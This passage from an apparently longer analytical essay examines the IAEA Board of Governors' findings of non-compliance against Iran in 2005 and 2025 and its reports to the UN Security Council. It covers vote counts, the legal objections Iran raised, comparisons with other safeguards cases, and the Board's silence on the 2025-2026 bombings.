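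Iran did not maintain the suspension. In June 2004 it announced that it would make centrifuges again and broke agency seals on some of the equipment. That November it renewed and widened the suspension in the Paris Agreement with the same three governments. On 1 August 2005, four days before it received the three governments' offer of a long-term settlement, Iran told the agency that it would restart its plant at Esfahan, which converts uranium ore concentrate into hexafluoride. The Board responded on 11 August with a resolution, IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), which urged Iran to voluntarily suspend the work again.

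Both sides could cite ElBaradei's next report, on 2 September. Sampling tended to support Iran's claim that most of the highly enriched uranium found on its equipment had come from abroad. But inspectors still could not verify Iran's account of its centrifuge programmes or rule out undeclared material.

### A finding without a report

Britain, France and Germany drafted the September resolution with American support, and their first version would have sent the case to the Security Council. Russia, China and the Non-Aligned Movement objected. The Los Angeles Times' *IAEA to Consider Action on Iran* reported emotional appeals on the eve of the vote to wait a week, by which time the annual rotation would have replaced ten members of the Board. The sponsors refused to wait, but they left open the timing of any report to the Security Council.

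On 24 September the Board adopted the text by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. Such votes are rare because the Board nearly always works by consensus. Langenbach, an analyst at the James Martin Center, counted only two in the previous two decades.

The text, published by the IAEA (2005), has three relevant paragraphs. The first finds that Iran's "many failures and breaches" amount to non-compliance under Article XII.C. The second says that Iran's concealment, the nature of its activities and the resulting lack of confidence raise questions within the Security Council's competence, which is the language of Article III.B.4. The third postpones the report and the notification to a later, unspecified meeting.

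The delay made it easier for Russia and China to abstain instead of voting no, and it kept Iran under threat. *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006) says the Board held back in September, and again in November, to give Iran another chance to choose diplomacy.

It is less clear whether the Board was entitled to wait. Christopher Ford, an American lawyer and former official, stresses in New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* that "shall report" is mandatory. Goldschmidt agrees that the Board must report a finding but points out that the Statute sets no time limit. Goldschmidt is right about the text, though a Board that waited for years would in effect have turned "shall" into "may". The Board waited nineteen weeks in Iran's case. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the agency, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Staying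 Credible* that in every other case the report followed within days of the finding.

The delay explains why diplomats argued over whether to call the Board's step a "referral" or a "report". "Referral" suggests that the Board hands the case to the Security Council and loses control of it. A "report" can inform the Council while the agency continues its own work on the case, as when the Board reported Libya in 2004 "for information purposes only". Findlay notes that only "report" appears in the legal texts, although Directors General and governors have often wrongly said "refer".

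After the September vote, ElBaradei told journalists that the issue remained "very much here in Vienna" (IAEA, *Transcript of the Director General´s Press Statement on Iran*, 2005). Straw described the same resolution as finding Iran non-compliant "whilst deferring" the report to the Council (*U.K. Foreign Secretary Jack Straw Welcomes IAEA Board Resolution on Iran’s Nuclear*, 2005). One specialist headlined a blog post *IAEA BoG Refers Iran … Kinda* (Lewis, 2005). Even Carlson, who writes about the meaning of non-compliance, dates the finding to 2006, the year of the report to the Council.

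The choice of word mattered more politically than legally, because the UN Charter lets the Security Council take up a threat to peace whether or not the IAEA sends it anything.

### February 2006 and the Council's demands

In January 2006 Iran removed agency seals at Natanz and two other sites and resumed what it called research and development on centrifuges. Britain, France and Germany said talks had reached an impasse and called a special Board meeting. According to Kerr's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, the three governments met the United States, Russia and China on 30 January and agreed that the Board would report Iran to the Security Council, but, as a compromise, the Council would take no action until after the Board's regular meeting in March.

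On 4 February the Board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to ask ElBaradei to report to the Security Council. He was to list the steps the Board required of Iran, including a full suspension of enrichment and ratification of the Additional Protocol, and to send all the agency's reports and resolutions on the case. His covering letter, which Annan (2006) circulated to the Council, is dated the same day.

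Iran retaliated, as it had warned it would. Within days it stopped acting as if the Additional Protocol were in force and asked the agency to remove every seal and camera that its basic agreement did not require. On 11 February it fed uranium hexafluoride into a single centrifuge, and four days later into a cascade of ten. In the short run, the report reduced inspectors' access and did not stop enrichment. Iran might have restarted enrichment anyway, since it had resumed centrifuge work before the vote.

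American officials told Kerr's magazine that they planned to seek a statement from the Security Council first, then a binding demand, then sanctions by mid- to late summer. The Council took these steps in that order, but more slowly. Its president issued a statement in March 2006. Resolution 1696 made suspension compulsory on 31 July, and Resolution 1737 imposed the first sanctions on 23 December, banning trade in sensitive nuclear and missile goods and freezing some assets.

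The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) counts six Security Council resolutions between 2006 and 2010 and says Iran did not comply with most of their requirements. The Council lifted these requirements in January 2016 under the 2015 nuclear deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered their return in August 2025, so the 2006 vote still has consequences twenty years later.

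### Did the designated seats decide it?

Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2005) and *IAEA* (2006) give the roll calls. Neither marks the designated members, but nearly all of them can be identified. Eleven were the states that keep such seats year after year, including India and South Africa. Latin America's designated seat belonged to either Argentina or Brazil. The last belonged to a fourth Western European state, and it doesn't matter which Western European state it was because all eight on the Board voted yes both times.

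Argentina and Brazil voted differently in September, so the table gives two possible counts for that vote. The first assumes that Argentina held the designated seat and the second that Brazil did. Each entry shows votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Group | September 2005 | February 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Board | 22–1–12 | 27–3–5 |
| Designated members | 10–0–3 or 9–0–4 | 12–0–1 |
| Elected members | 12–1–9 or 13–1–8 | 15–3–4 |
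| Nuclear-weapon states | 3–0–2 | 5–0–0 |
| Non-Aligned Movement | 5–1–8 | 8–3–5 |
| Members outside the Movement | 17–0–4 | 19–0–0 |

(Langenbach, writing between the two votes, put the Movement's strength on the Board at fifteen. Its membership gives fourteen in September and sixteen in February.)

Designated members supported both resolutions more strongly than elected members did, but elected members alone would have passed both. The next table, which includes only votes for and against, shows how far that result depends on the abstentions and the Movement's division.

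| Assumption | September, whole Board | September, elected only | February, whole Board | February, elected only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes as cast | 22–1 | 12–1 or 13–1 | 27–3 | 15–3 |
| Every abstainer votes no | 22–13 | 12–10 or 13–9 | 27–8 | 15–7 |
| Every Movement member votes no | 17–14 | 8–12 or 9–12 | 19–16 | 8–14 |

Given how governments voted, the designated seats did not change the outcome of either vote. Both resolutions would have passed among elected members alone, even if every abstainer had voted no. The larger Board provided for in the 1999 amendment would not have changed the outcomes either. If all eight extra members and every abstainer had opposed the September resolution, it would have passed by 22 to 21.

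The last row, by contrast, shows that if the Movement had voted as a bloc against the resolutions, both would have failed among elected members but passed on the full Board. The designated seats therefore gave the Western governments a majority even against a united Movement, but the Movement was so divided that those governments never needed this advantage. In September, a united Movement could have defeated the resolution only if Russia, China, Brazil and Mexico had also voted no, and then only by 18 to 17.

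These counts hold every government's vote fixed, which is a limitation because designated members also wrote the texts and did much of the persuading. All six governments at the January meeting held designated seats, but they were there mainly because five had vetoes in the Security Council and Germany was one of the three European negotiators. Before the September vote, the Los Angeles Times called Russia the key player because of its Security Council veto, although on the Board Russia had one vote out of 35, the same as Ecuador.

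### How the Movement split

Before the September vote, the Movement opposed sending Iran to the Council. In the vote, five of its members (Ecuador, Ghana, India, Peru and Singapore) supported the finding, eight abstained and only Venezuela voted against. In February, half of the Movement's members on the Board voted to report Iran to the Council, casting almost a third of the votes in favor. All the votes against and all the abstentions also came from the Movement.

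Nuclear Engineering International reported in 2005 that Iran expected the ten members who joined the Board that September to be friendlier than the ten who left. The new members were slightly friendlier. Five of the departing members had supported the September resolution and five had abstained. On the February 2006 resolution, five of the new members voted for, two voted against and three abstained.

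All five additional votes came from governments that had abstained in September and were still on the Board: Brazil, China, Russia, Sri Lanka and Yemen. The larger majority therefore did not result from the rotation of Board members.

Findlay suggests that governments had come to use abstention to avoid judging difficult technical evidence. Abstaining also let members of the Non-Aligned Movement avoid choosing between Iran and the Western governments. The Movement can adopt a common statement because the statement binds nobody, but each governor votes on instructions from a government with its own trade interests, neighbours and alliances. Iran tried to deter governments from voting yes, and by 19 October it had banned imports from several countries that had done so.

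### Russia, China, Brazil and Egypt

Russia's nuclear chief, Alexander Rumyantsev, said Russia abstained in September because it supported the Board's demands but disagreed with the resolution's ambiguous reading of events in Iran. Russia also feared that a report would provoke Iran into ending its cooperation with inspectors. Over the winter, Russia tried to negotiate its own deal, under which Iran would part-own an enrichment plant on Russian soil. The United States and the Europeans backed the idea, partly to win Russia's support for a report. When Iran resumed centrifuge work during these talks, Russia had less reason to protect it, and the January compromise allowed another month for the talks.

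China had also wanted to keep the case in Vienna, and it voted yes on the same terms. Neither Russia nor China gave up much, since each could still veto or weaken sanctions in the Security Council. But their votes mattered, because the Council would probably not have acted on a report that both had opposed.

Brazil had reasons to be careful in September. It was about to open its own enrichment plant at Resende, had recently argued with the agency over how much of the centrifuges inspectors could see, and had no Additional Protocol. It could have seen a resolution pressing Iran to suspend enrichment and ratify a protocol as an awkward precedent. Iran's actions in January and the agreement among the five permanent members probably made it easier for Brazil to vote yes, but they don't prove why it did.

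Egypt was not on the Board in September. In February it obtained, in return for its vote, a line in the preamble saying that a solution in Iran would help bring about a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The United States had resisted the wording because it alluded to Israel. The line did not oblige Israel to do anything, but it let Egypt vote against a fellow member of the Movement without dropping its oldest complaint about the nuclear order. Egypt was also in a delicate position because ElBaradei had reported Egypt's failures to declare nuclear material a year earlier.

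### Was India pressed?

Nuclear Engineering International reported that India's vote for the September resolution surprised observers, who attributed it to India's new relationship with the United States. Two months earlier, the two governments had announced the nuclear cooperation plan that led to India's exemption from the exporters' rules in 2008. The plan needed changes to American law, so members of Congress had leverage.

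American politicians and officials openly put pressure on India over the votes. Tom Lantos, the senior Democrat on the House International Relations Committee, warned in September 2005 that India would face serious consequences if it ignored American concerns about Iran. In January 2006 the American ambassador, David Mulford, said the effect on Congress would be "devastating" if India did not vote against Iran. India's government protested and denied any link. A year later Stephen Rademaker, who had been a senior State Department official at the time of the votes, said in New Delhi that India's votes had been "coerced".

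The United States almost certainly pressed India, but it is harder to show that the pressure changed India's vote. India had its own reasons to worry about Iran's programme, whose centrifuge technology came from A.Q. Khan's network in Pakistan. Indian officials also said they had helped keep the case in Vienna and win time for diplomacy, which was true of the September 2005 resolution.

But that defence doesn't cover the finding itself. When India explained its September vote, it said it opposed declaring Iran non-compliant, although the first paragraph of the resolution did just that. In voting for a legal finding it said it disagreed with, India was not acting much like a judge. Outside pressure, or at least the wish to please Washington, explains the vote more convincingly than India's view of the evidence.

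Both resolutions would have passed without India's vote. Even if India and all the abstainers had voted no in September, the finding would still have passed by 21 to 14. India's vote was politically valuable to the sponsors because it showed that a leading member of the Movement had sided with them.

### The objection that nobody had found diversion

Iran called the finding unlawful from the start. It sent formal objections in November 2005, which the IAEA (2005) circulated to members. In a 2008 letter published by the United Nations (2008), Iran also called the Security Council's involvement unlawful.

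Iran's main argument is that non-compliance under Article XII.C means diverting nuclear material to military use, and that the agency had found no diversion. *Iran's (Non-)Compliance with its Non-Proliferation Obligations Revisited* quotes Iran as saying that no agency report had ever mentioned non-compliance in this sense.

The second premise was largely correct. By late 2004 inspectors had accounted for all the material Iran had declared and concluded that none of it had gone to prohibited activities. They could not conclude the same about any material Iran had not declared.

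The first premise is much weaker. Article XII.C requires inspectors to check compliance with the promise against military use and with "all other conditions" in the agreement. The article was drafted for agency assistance projects, which leaves some room for argument, but its words plainly reach beyond diversion. Reporting nuclear material is one of the basic conditions of Iran's agreement. Iran was right that the rules it then followed did not yet require it to declare the Natanz plant, because it was not about to bring nuclear material there. But it had no such excuse for testing centrifuges elsewhere with undeclared uranium.

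Article 19 mentions diversion, which supports Iran's argument a little, but it applies when the agency cannot verify that there has been none. Carlson, who draws on a review of the negotiations written largely by American participants, says the drafters wanted the Board to be able to act on strong suspicion, because inspectors would rarely be able to prove diversion. He doesn't think any doubt is enough, and says the Board should judge on the balance of probabilities and give the state every reasonable chance to explain itself. In 2005 the Board did not mention Article 19 and based its finding on breaches that Iran had largely admitted.

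Daniel Joyner, an American law professor, raises a related objection in Arms Control Law's *New IAEA DG report on Iran Still Incorrect on the Legal Mandate* (2013). The agency claims a duty to verify that a state has declared everything, and it cites Board decisions as authority. Joyner replies that the Board cannot settle the agency's legal powers by its own decisions. That is a fair point, but the agency's case doesn't rest only on those decisions. Iran had accepted safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, and as Carlson argues, if the agency could check only what a state declared, a state could escape the rules by declaring nothing. In any case, inspectors had already found the undeclared activities on which the 2005 finding relied.

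Joyner argues more convincingly in New Paradigms Forum's *IAEA Legal Standards* that non-compliance with a safeguards agreement is not automatically a breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board never found that Iran had tried to make a bomb. Politicians blurred the distinction between the two agreements, and in his statement Straw referred to Iran's obligations under the treaty rather than under its safeguards agreement.

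### The objection that the breaches were old

The September finding cites the November 2003 report, and its preamble acknowledges "good progress" since then in correcting the breaches. Critics ask why the Board condemned Iran for failures it was already remedying, if the purpose of Article XII.C is to make a state remedy its failures.

Under the IAEA Statute, the Board calls for a remedy of any non-compliance that it finds "to have occurred", so correcting a breach later doesn't erase it. Otherwise, a state could conceal its work until inspectors found it, then correct its records without having to account for the past. Iran's corrections were also incomplete, since important questions about its centrifuges remained open after two and a half years of inspections.

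The objection does help explain the timing of the Board's finding. The Board already knew of most of the breaches in November 2003, but it acted only in September 2005, after Iran had restarted conversion, which its safeguards agreement allowed. Jenkins says openly that the Board's earlier restraint was a political decision to support the bargain made in Tehran, and that almost all its members were content with it. Once Iran ended its side of the bargain, the Europeans no longer felt bound by theirs. The finding had a sound legal basis but a political trigger, which the Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) could point to when it blamed the vote on "certain powers with excessive ambitions".

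Iran also tried to justify the concealment in a notice that the IAEA (2005) circulated in August. Iran accused major parties to the treaty of breaking their own promises on disarmament and peaceful nuclear trade, and said that interference with its contracts had forced it to be discreet. The complaint about trade had some truth to it, since the United States had spent years discouraging suppliers. But Iran could have hidden its suppliers from Washington and still declared the uranium to the inspectors.

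### The objection about the voluntary suspension

Critics have a stronger case about enrichment. The treaty lets Iran enrich uranium under safeguards, and Iran had promised to stop only as a voluntary gesture. A Board resolution called the suspension "voluntary" and "non legally binding" but deplored Iran's failure to restore it. By February 2006, the Board was calling it a required step. Rumyantsev had said in 2005 that others could only "advise and recommend" a moratorium.

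Defenders can reply that the finding of non-compliance did not depend on the suspension, because the first paragraph of the September resolution concerns only the earlier breaches. Security Council Report's *GOV/2005/77* wrongly gives Iran's refusal to suspend enrichment and ratify the Additional Protocol as the ground for the finding. The Board also only "urged" Iran to act in September, which creates no legal duty.

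That reply defends the finding of non-compliance but not the demands that followed. Article 18 of the safeguards agreement lets the Board require action that is essential and urgent for verification, but the September resolution does not invoke it, and inspectors can verify an enrichment plant while it runs. The Board turned Iran's voluntary promise to suspend enrichment into a request, and in July 2006 the Security Council made it a legal obligation, using powers that the IAEA lacks. The Council may lawfully do this when it sees a threat to peace, but the obligation was still new and unequal. The treaty places no such obligation on other states, and all five governments with a veto on the Council run enrichment plants or have run them.

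### The objection about the missing word

The process in Article XII.C begins with inspectors reporting non-compliance. Iran's envoy argued that the inspectors had never reported any, so the Board could not act under the article.

ElBaradei had deliberately avoided the word "non-compliance" and used "breaches" instead. Findlay recounts that in 2003 the Bush administration pressed the secretariat to use "non-compliance", hoping to trigger a report to the Security Council, while Britain, France and Germany wanted to protect their talks with Iran. Before choosing, ElBaradei asked the agency's lawyers, who advised that he had discretion over the word and that "non-compliance", "breach" and "failure to comply" meant the same thing.

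Iran could fairly say that omitting the word "non-compliance" departed from practice, since Directors General had used it in every earlier case. But the omission does not seem to have disadvantaged Iran. The report listed what Iran had failed to declare, and Goldschmidt calls separating a breach of an obligation to comply from non-compliance "a distinction without a difference". The Board had also found Libya non-compliant in 2004 on a report that did not use the word. ElBaradei told an Iranian broadcaster after the vote that he had reported breaches and that it was up to the Board to judge whether they were non-compliance.

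### Who could overrule the Board?

Article XVII of the Statute sends unsettled disputes about its interpretation to the International Court of Justice, and the Board or the General Conference can ask the court for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises it. Nobody has asked the court whether the finding against Iran was lawful. Iran's safeguards agreement provides for arbitration but, like other agreements of its kind, excludes disputes over Board findings under Article 19. A state that thinks the Board has misjudged it must therefore persuade the governments that made the finding to change their minds.

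An international commission on non-proliferation recommended in 2009 that the agency keep essentially to technical criteria when judging compliance and leave political judgments to the Security Council. Jenkins, in his Arms Control Association article, prefers the Board's discretion because it leaves room for diplomacy and for giving a state the benefit of the doubt. He adds that giving the decision to the Director General, ElBaradei, would not have made it neutral. ElBaradei opposed the September finding and did little to hide it, and Jenkins thinks he would most likely never have found Iran non-compliant.

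## Unequal enforcement: whether the Board treats like cases alike

Iran really had hidden nuclear work from inspectors when the Board found it non-compliant in 2005. But other states had hidden nuclear work too, and some of them got off more lightly. A difference in outcome does not prove unequal enforcement, because one breach can be worse than another. A critic needs two cases that match in three respects and end differently:

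- the breach, meaning how much nuclear material the state failed to declare and how useful the work was for a weapon
- concealment, meaning how long the state hid the work and whether it misled inspectors
- cooperation, meaning what the state did once inspectors started asking

No two cases match exactly, and the Board has found only six states non-compliant: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

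### Four cases from 2004 to 2011

| Case | Breach | Concealment | Cooperation | Board's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2004 | Bought centrifuges, uranium hexafluoride and a warhead design | Years of black-market purchases | Renounced the programme and let it be shipped out | Non-compliance; report to the Security Council for information |
| South Korea, 2004 | Enriched 0.2 grams of uranium, some of it to 77%; separated 0.7 grams of plutonium | Up to two decades; refused visits to a laser laboratory | Disclosed the enrichment, then opened sites and records | "Serious concern"; no finding |
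| Egypt, 2005 | Failed to report about 67 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride and some small experiments | Years of missing reports, though its scientists published some of the work | Gave access and corrected its reports | Discussion; no finding |
| Syria, 2011 | Very likely built a secret reactor | Denied it and cleared the ruins | Allowed one visit to the site, then refused | Non-compliance; report to the Security Council |

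South Korea's experiments became known because it had just accepted the Additional Protocol. Its first declaration under the protocol, in August 2004, revealed that scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. The government said they had acted without its knowledge. Inspectors also established that other scientists had separated plutonium in the early 1980s. ElBaradei called the failure to report the experiments a matter of serious concern. In November the Board's chairman repeated that phrase in a summary, which also noted that the quantities were small and that nothing suggested the work had continued. The chairman closed the discussion without a vote.

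Egypt's case began when agency staff noticed publications by Egyptian nuclear scientists that described work Egypt had never declared. None of it involved enrichment. The Board discussed ElBaradei's report in March 2005 and again made no finding.

Goldschmidt later argued that the Board should have found both South Korea and Egypt non-compliant. South Korea had a seat on the Board while the Board considered its case, and ten months later it voted to find Iran non-compliant. Egypt voted in February 2006 to report Iran to the Security Council.

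Libya had gone much further than either. It had bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from A.Q. Khan's network, then told Britain and the United States about the programme and announced in December 2003 that it was giving it up. In March 2004 the Board found Libya non-compliant and commended it in the same resolution.

Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, Syria, in September 2007. Inspectors visited the cleared site in June 2008 and found particles of processed uranium. Syria then refused further access to the site. In May 2011 the Director General concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor, and in June the Board found Syria non-compliant by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted no, and the Security Council took no action.

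The Non-Aligned Movement objected less to the evidence than to what the Board had left out. In *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2020), the Movement complains that Israel's attack and some member states' delay in providing information severely hampered the agency's work, and it "deeply regrets" that the Board never expressed itself clearly on this. The complaint is partly fair, since bombing a suspected reactor destroys evidence, but Syria destroyed more of it by clearing the ruins before inspectors arrived.

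### Alliance or conduct?

Alliances could explain all four outcomes. South Korea is an American treaty ally and Egypt a close partner, and neither received a finding of non-compliance. Libya was making peace with Washington, and its finding was gently worded. Syria was an adversary, and the Board reported it without softening language. Conduct could explain the outcomes equally well. South Korea and Egypt had committed small breaches and cooperated, while Syria had probably built a reactor and would not discuss it.

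Iran's history helps to separate the two explanations. In November 2003 the United States wanted a finding against Iran, whose breaches were much larger than South Korea's. The Board waited until Iran's bargain with the Europeans collapsed, which suggests that enmity with Washington did not decide these cases.

The Board's treatment of Romania and South Korea is hard to explain by conduct alone. In 1992 Romania's new government told the agency that the communist regime had separated about a tenth of a gram of plutonium in 1985. The Board found non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council for information. South Korea separated about seven times as much plutonium, also enriched uranium, and turned inspectors away from the laser laboratory, but the Board did not find it non-compliant.

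Romania and South Korea are the nearest thing to a matched pair, and the Board was easier on South Korea. This is probably because a finding of non-compliance had come to carry more serious consequences. The finding did Romania no harm in 1992, but by late 2004 governments were arguing over whether a finding against Iran would lead to sanctions, and few wanted to attach the same label to South Korea. Friendship with the West seems a weaker explanation, because Romania was seeking that friendship in 1992.

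So a state's cooperation explains fairly well how severely the Board treated it, but not why the Board made no finding of non-compliance against South Korea or Egypt. Article XII.C makes no exception for small quantities or cooperative governments. Carlson's narrower reading, which reserves non-compliance for serious breaches, would justify the Board's decisions in both cases but would make its finding against Romania a mistake. Under either reading, the Board has not applied one standard.

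### The finding of June 2025

The second Iranian case began when inspectors detected uranium traces at places Iran had never declared. The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024) records two of the Board's earlier demands for an explanation, which passed by 26 votes to 2 in November 2022 and by 20 to 2 in June 2024. Abstentions rose from five to twelve between the two votes.

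The Board went further on 12 June 2025. Its resolution, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), "finds" that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constitute non-compliance. The failures concern undeclared material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, three places the agency linked to a structured secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. The resolution also invokes Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, which the Board had left out in 2005, and finds that the agency cannot verify that Iran has diverted no material to weapons. As in 2005, the Board postponed reporting Iran to the Security Council.

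Iran's old work and South Korea's both ended in the early 2000s or before, but the two countries behaved differently afterwards. South Korea opened its laboratories and let inspectors take samples. According to the resolution, Iran "sanitized" locations, gave inaccurate explanations and moved material or contaminated equipment out of Turquzabad in 2018 to places the agency still cannot identify. Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2025), replies in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* that a 2015 Board resolution had already closed all questions about Iran's past. But inspectors did not sample Turquzabad until 2019, and a decision to close known questions cannot reasonably cover a site they had not yet visited.

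Iran reacted to the June vote by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at Fordow, DW reported. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day.

### Four votes in fifteen months

| Date | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote | Main decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | 2 | Found Iran non-compliant and postponed the report |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | 1 | Demanded an account of Iran's uranium and access to verify it |
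| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | 1 | Recalled the finding and repeated the demands |
| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | 1 | Reported Iran to the Security Council |

Russia and China opposed all four resolutions. Burkina Faso joined them in June 2025, and Niger joined them on the other three. Oman Observer's *IAEA board passes resolution* (2026) reported that Venezuela could not vote in June 2026. Ynet's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) reported that the one state that did not vote then was behind on its dues.

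The Board had the same members for the last three votes, because membership changes once a year, in late September. Support therefore grew from 19 to 23 through governments changing their minds. A net four governments moved from abstaining to voting yes, even though Iran was attacked again in February 2026 and might have expected more sympathy.

After the June war, Iran and the agency worked out a procedure for resuming inspections. Iran immediately responded to the November 2025 resolution by formally cancelling that procedure, according to Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran had reacted similarly in 2006, so the resolution's sponsors probably expected this.

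### When did the Board find Iran non-compliant?

Press accounts disagree about when the Board made its finding against Iran. Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) and ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) date it to June 2025. Davenport and Rostampour's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates it to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the bombed sites. IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) mentions findings in both months.

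The resolutions show that the Board made its finding against Iran in June 2025. The June 2026 resolution, IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), only "recalls" that finding and regrets that Iran has not remedied it.

Iran's defence depends on the date of the finding. After the September vote, foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei said that Iran had not been non-compliant and that the supposed violations resulted from the American and Israeli attacks, according to IntelliNews. That does not answer a finding the Board made the day before the attacks began, about sites that inspectors had been asking about for six years. It would be a serious answer to a finding made in June 2026, and it does bear on the Board's later complaint that Iran will not account for its enriched uranium or admit inspectors.

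The Board reported Iran to the Security Council about 65 weeks after the finding, compared with 19 weeks in 2005–06. When the United States, Britain, France and Germany introduced the September resolution, they called reporting a "mandatory obligation" that served "one narrow purpose". But the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the text of their speech, also says that the Board had put off reporting to give Iran time in June, September and November 2025, and again in March and June 2026. Because the Board can postpone this duty repeatedly, reporting is in practice a threat it can use when it likes. South Korea and Egypt never faced that threat because the Board made no finding to report in their cases.

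### What the Security Council has done

The report has had little effect at the Security Council. The main UN sanctions on Iran had already returned in September 2025, through a procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal that did not require the Board's help. Russia and China say that return was unlawful. On 10 September 2026, the day after the Board's vote, they again rejected the legitimacy of the committee that oversees the sanctions and effectively blocked its work, according to *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026).

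A week later, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the mandate of the experts meant to monitor the sanctions. Eleven members of the Council voted for it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. Nichols (2026) explains in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the panel had existed only on paper because the Council had failed for a year to agree on its members. Russia argued that all Council consideration of Iran's nuclear programme had ended on 18 October 2025, when the resolution endorsing the 2015 deal expired, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

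The General Assembly debated the veto on 1 October, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). On 27 October the Council met to discuss the Board's report. Press TV's *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, says Russia rejected the meeting's legality. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi used the meeting to ask Iran for immediate access.

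Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation that works on preventing wars, had predicted this outcome. In an interview quoted in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026), he called the Board's resolution "an exercise in futility". The same kind of report led to six Security Council resolutions after 2006. The law had not changed by 2026, but Russia and China, which had voted for the 2006 report, voted against the new one.

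### Haves against have-nots

All five nuclear-weapon states voted to report Iran in February 2006, but they split three to two in the September 2026 vote, and two of them were Iran's most important defenders. The 2026 vote does not fit the simple view that states with the bomb use the Board to discipline states without it.

At least 18 of the 23 yes votes came from states without nuclear weapons. Only three nuclear-weapon states can have voted yes, and the count of 18 assumes that India and Pakistan did too. Thirteen states without nuclear weapons cosponsored the text, besides Germany, which helped to draft it. They included Chile and Peru, both members of the Non-Aligned Movement, and Argentina, which has its own enrichment technology and no Additional Protocol.

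The designated members did not decide this vote either. Diplomats named the three opponents (Russia, China and Niger) but not everyone else, so we can't count exactly how the designated and elected members split. Russia and China hold two of the thirteen designated seats, so at most eleven yes votes came from designated members and at least twelve from elected ones. Even if all eight abstainers were elected members and had joined Niger, the only elected opponent, in voting no, the report would have passed among the elected members by 12 to 9.

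In November 2025 the Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) complained that Western governments had exploited their numerical dominance on the Board. Those governments do have more than their share of seats, but they didn't need the extra ones in September 2026. Baghaei had a stronger case when he denied that the resolution expressed an international consensus, since about a third of the Board had opposed it or withheld support.

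Whether a state has a powerful ally explains its treatment better than whether it has nuclear weapons. In the UN Security Council, where each has a veto, Russia and China protected Syria after 2011 and are protecting Iran now. The United States has protected Israel in the same way. A state without such an ally has to rely on the Board's goodwill, whether or not it has nuclear technology.

The simple view is still right that the heaviest rules apply only to states without nuclear weapons, however evenly the Board enforces them.

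### The bombing of inspected sites

Iran's strongest complaint today is about the use of force against it. Israel attacked its nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. Both attacked Iran again in February 2026, in a war that has damaged more nuclear sites. Iran had opened its declared enrichment plants to inspectors before the two states bombed them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the United States to keep nuclear weapons, and Israel has never joined the treaty. The Board then demanded that Iran let the inspectors back in.

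In *Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russia*, Russia's ambassador, Ulyanov (2025), said that the sites had been under constant monitoring with no questions about diversion, and that the strikes had destroyed the agency's equipment. He is right that inspectors had been counting the material at Natanz and Fordow. But there were two reasons for concern, though neither gave anyone a right to bomb the plants. The material included uranium enriched to 60%, for which Iran had no convincing civilian use, and the agency could not say whether undeclared material existed elsewhere.

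The Board held two extraordinary meetings about the attacks in 2025 but did not condemn them. The Russian Federation (2025) said that by November the agency had gone five months without responding appropriately and that its safeguards were turning into "a weapon against undesirable countries". In its resolution that month, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), the Board regretted that Iran had provided no information about its uranium for five months, but did not mention the bombing at the start of that period. Its June 2026 resolution doesn't mention the bombing either.

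The Board has not always been so quiet.

| Attack | Were the sites under safeguards? | Board's response |
|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Yes | Condemned Israel within a week |
| Israel on Dair Alzour in Syria, 2007 | No; Syria had not declared the site | None |
| Russia on nuclear sites in Ukraine, from 2022 | Yes | Deplored Russia's actions in several resolutions |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Yes, at the declared enrichment plants | No condemnation in its later resolutions on Iran |

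Comparing like cases gives a clearer answer here than it does for safeguards breaches. The Security Council, including the United States, also voted unanimously to condemn Israel in 1981. The case of Ukraine shows that the Board does sometimes criticise a nuclear-weapon state. Russia seized and occupied a working power station, which put more civilians at risk than the strikes on Natanz did, and Iraq in 1981 was not under a finding of non-compliance. These differences might justify a milder resolution about Iran, but they do not justify saying nothing. The most likely reason for the silence is that the United States was one of the attackers and many Board members are its allies.

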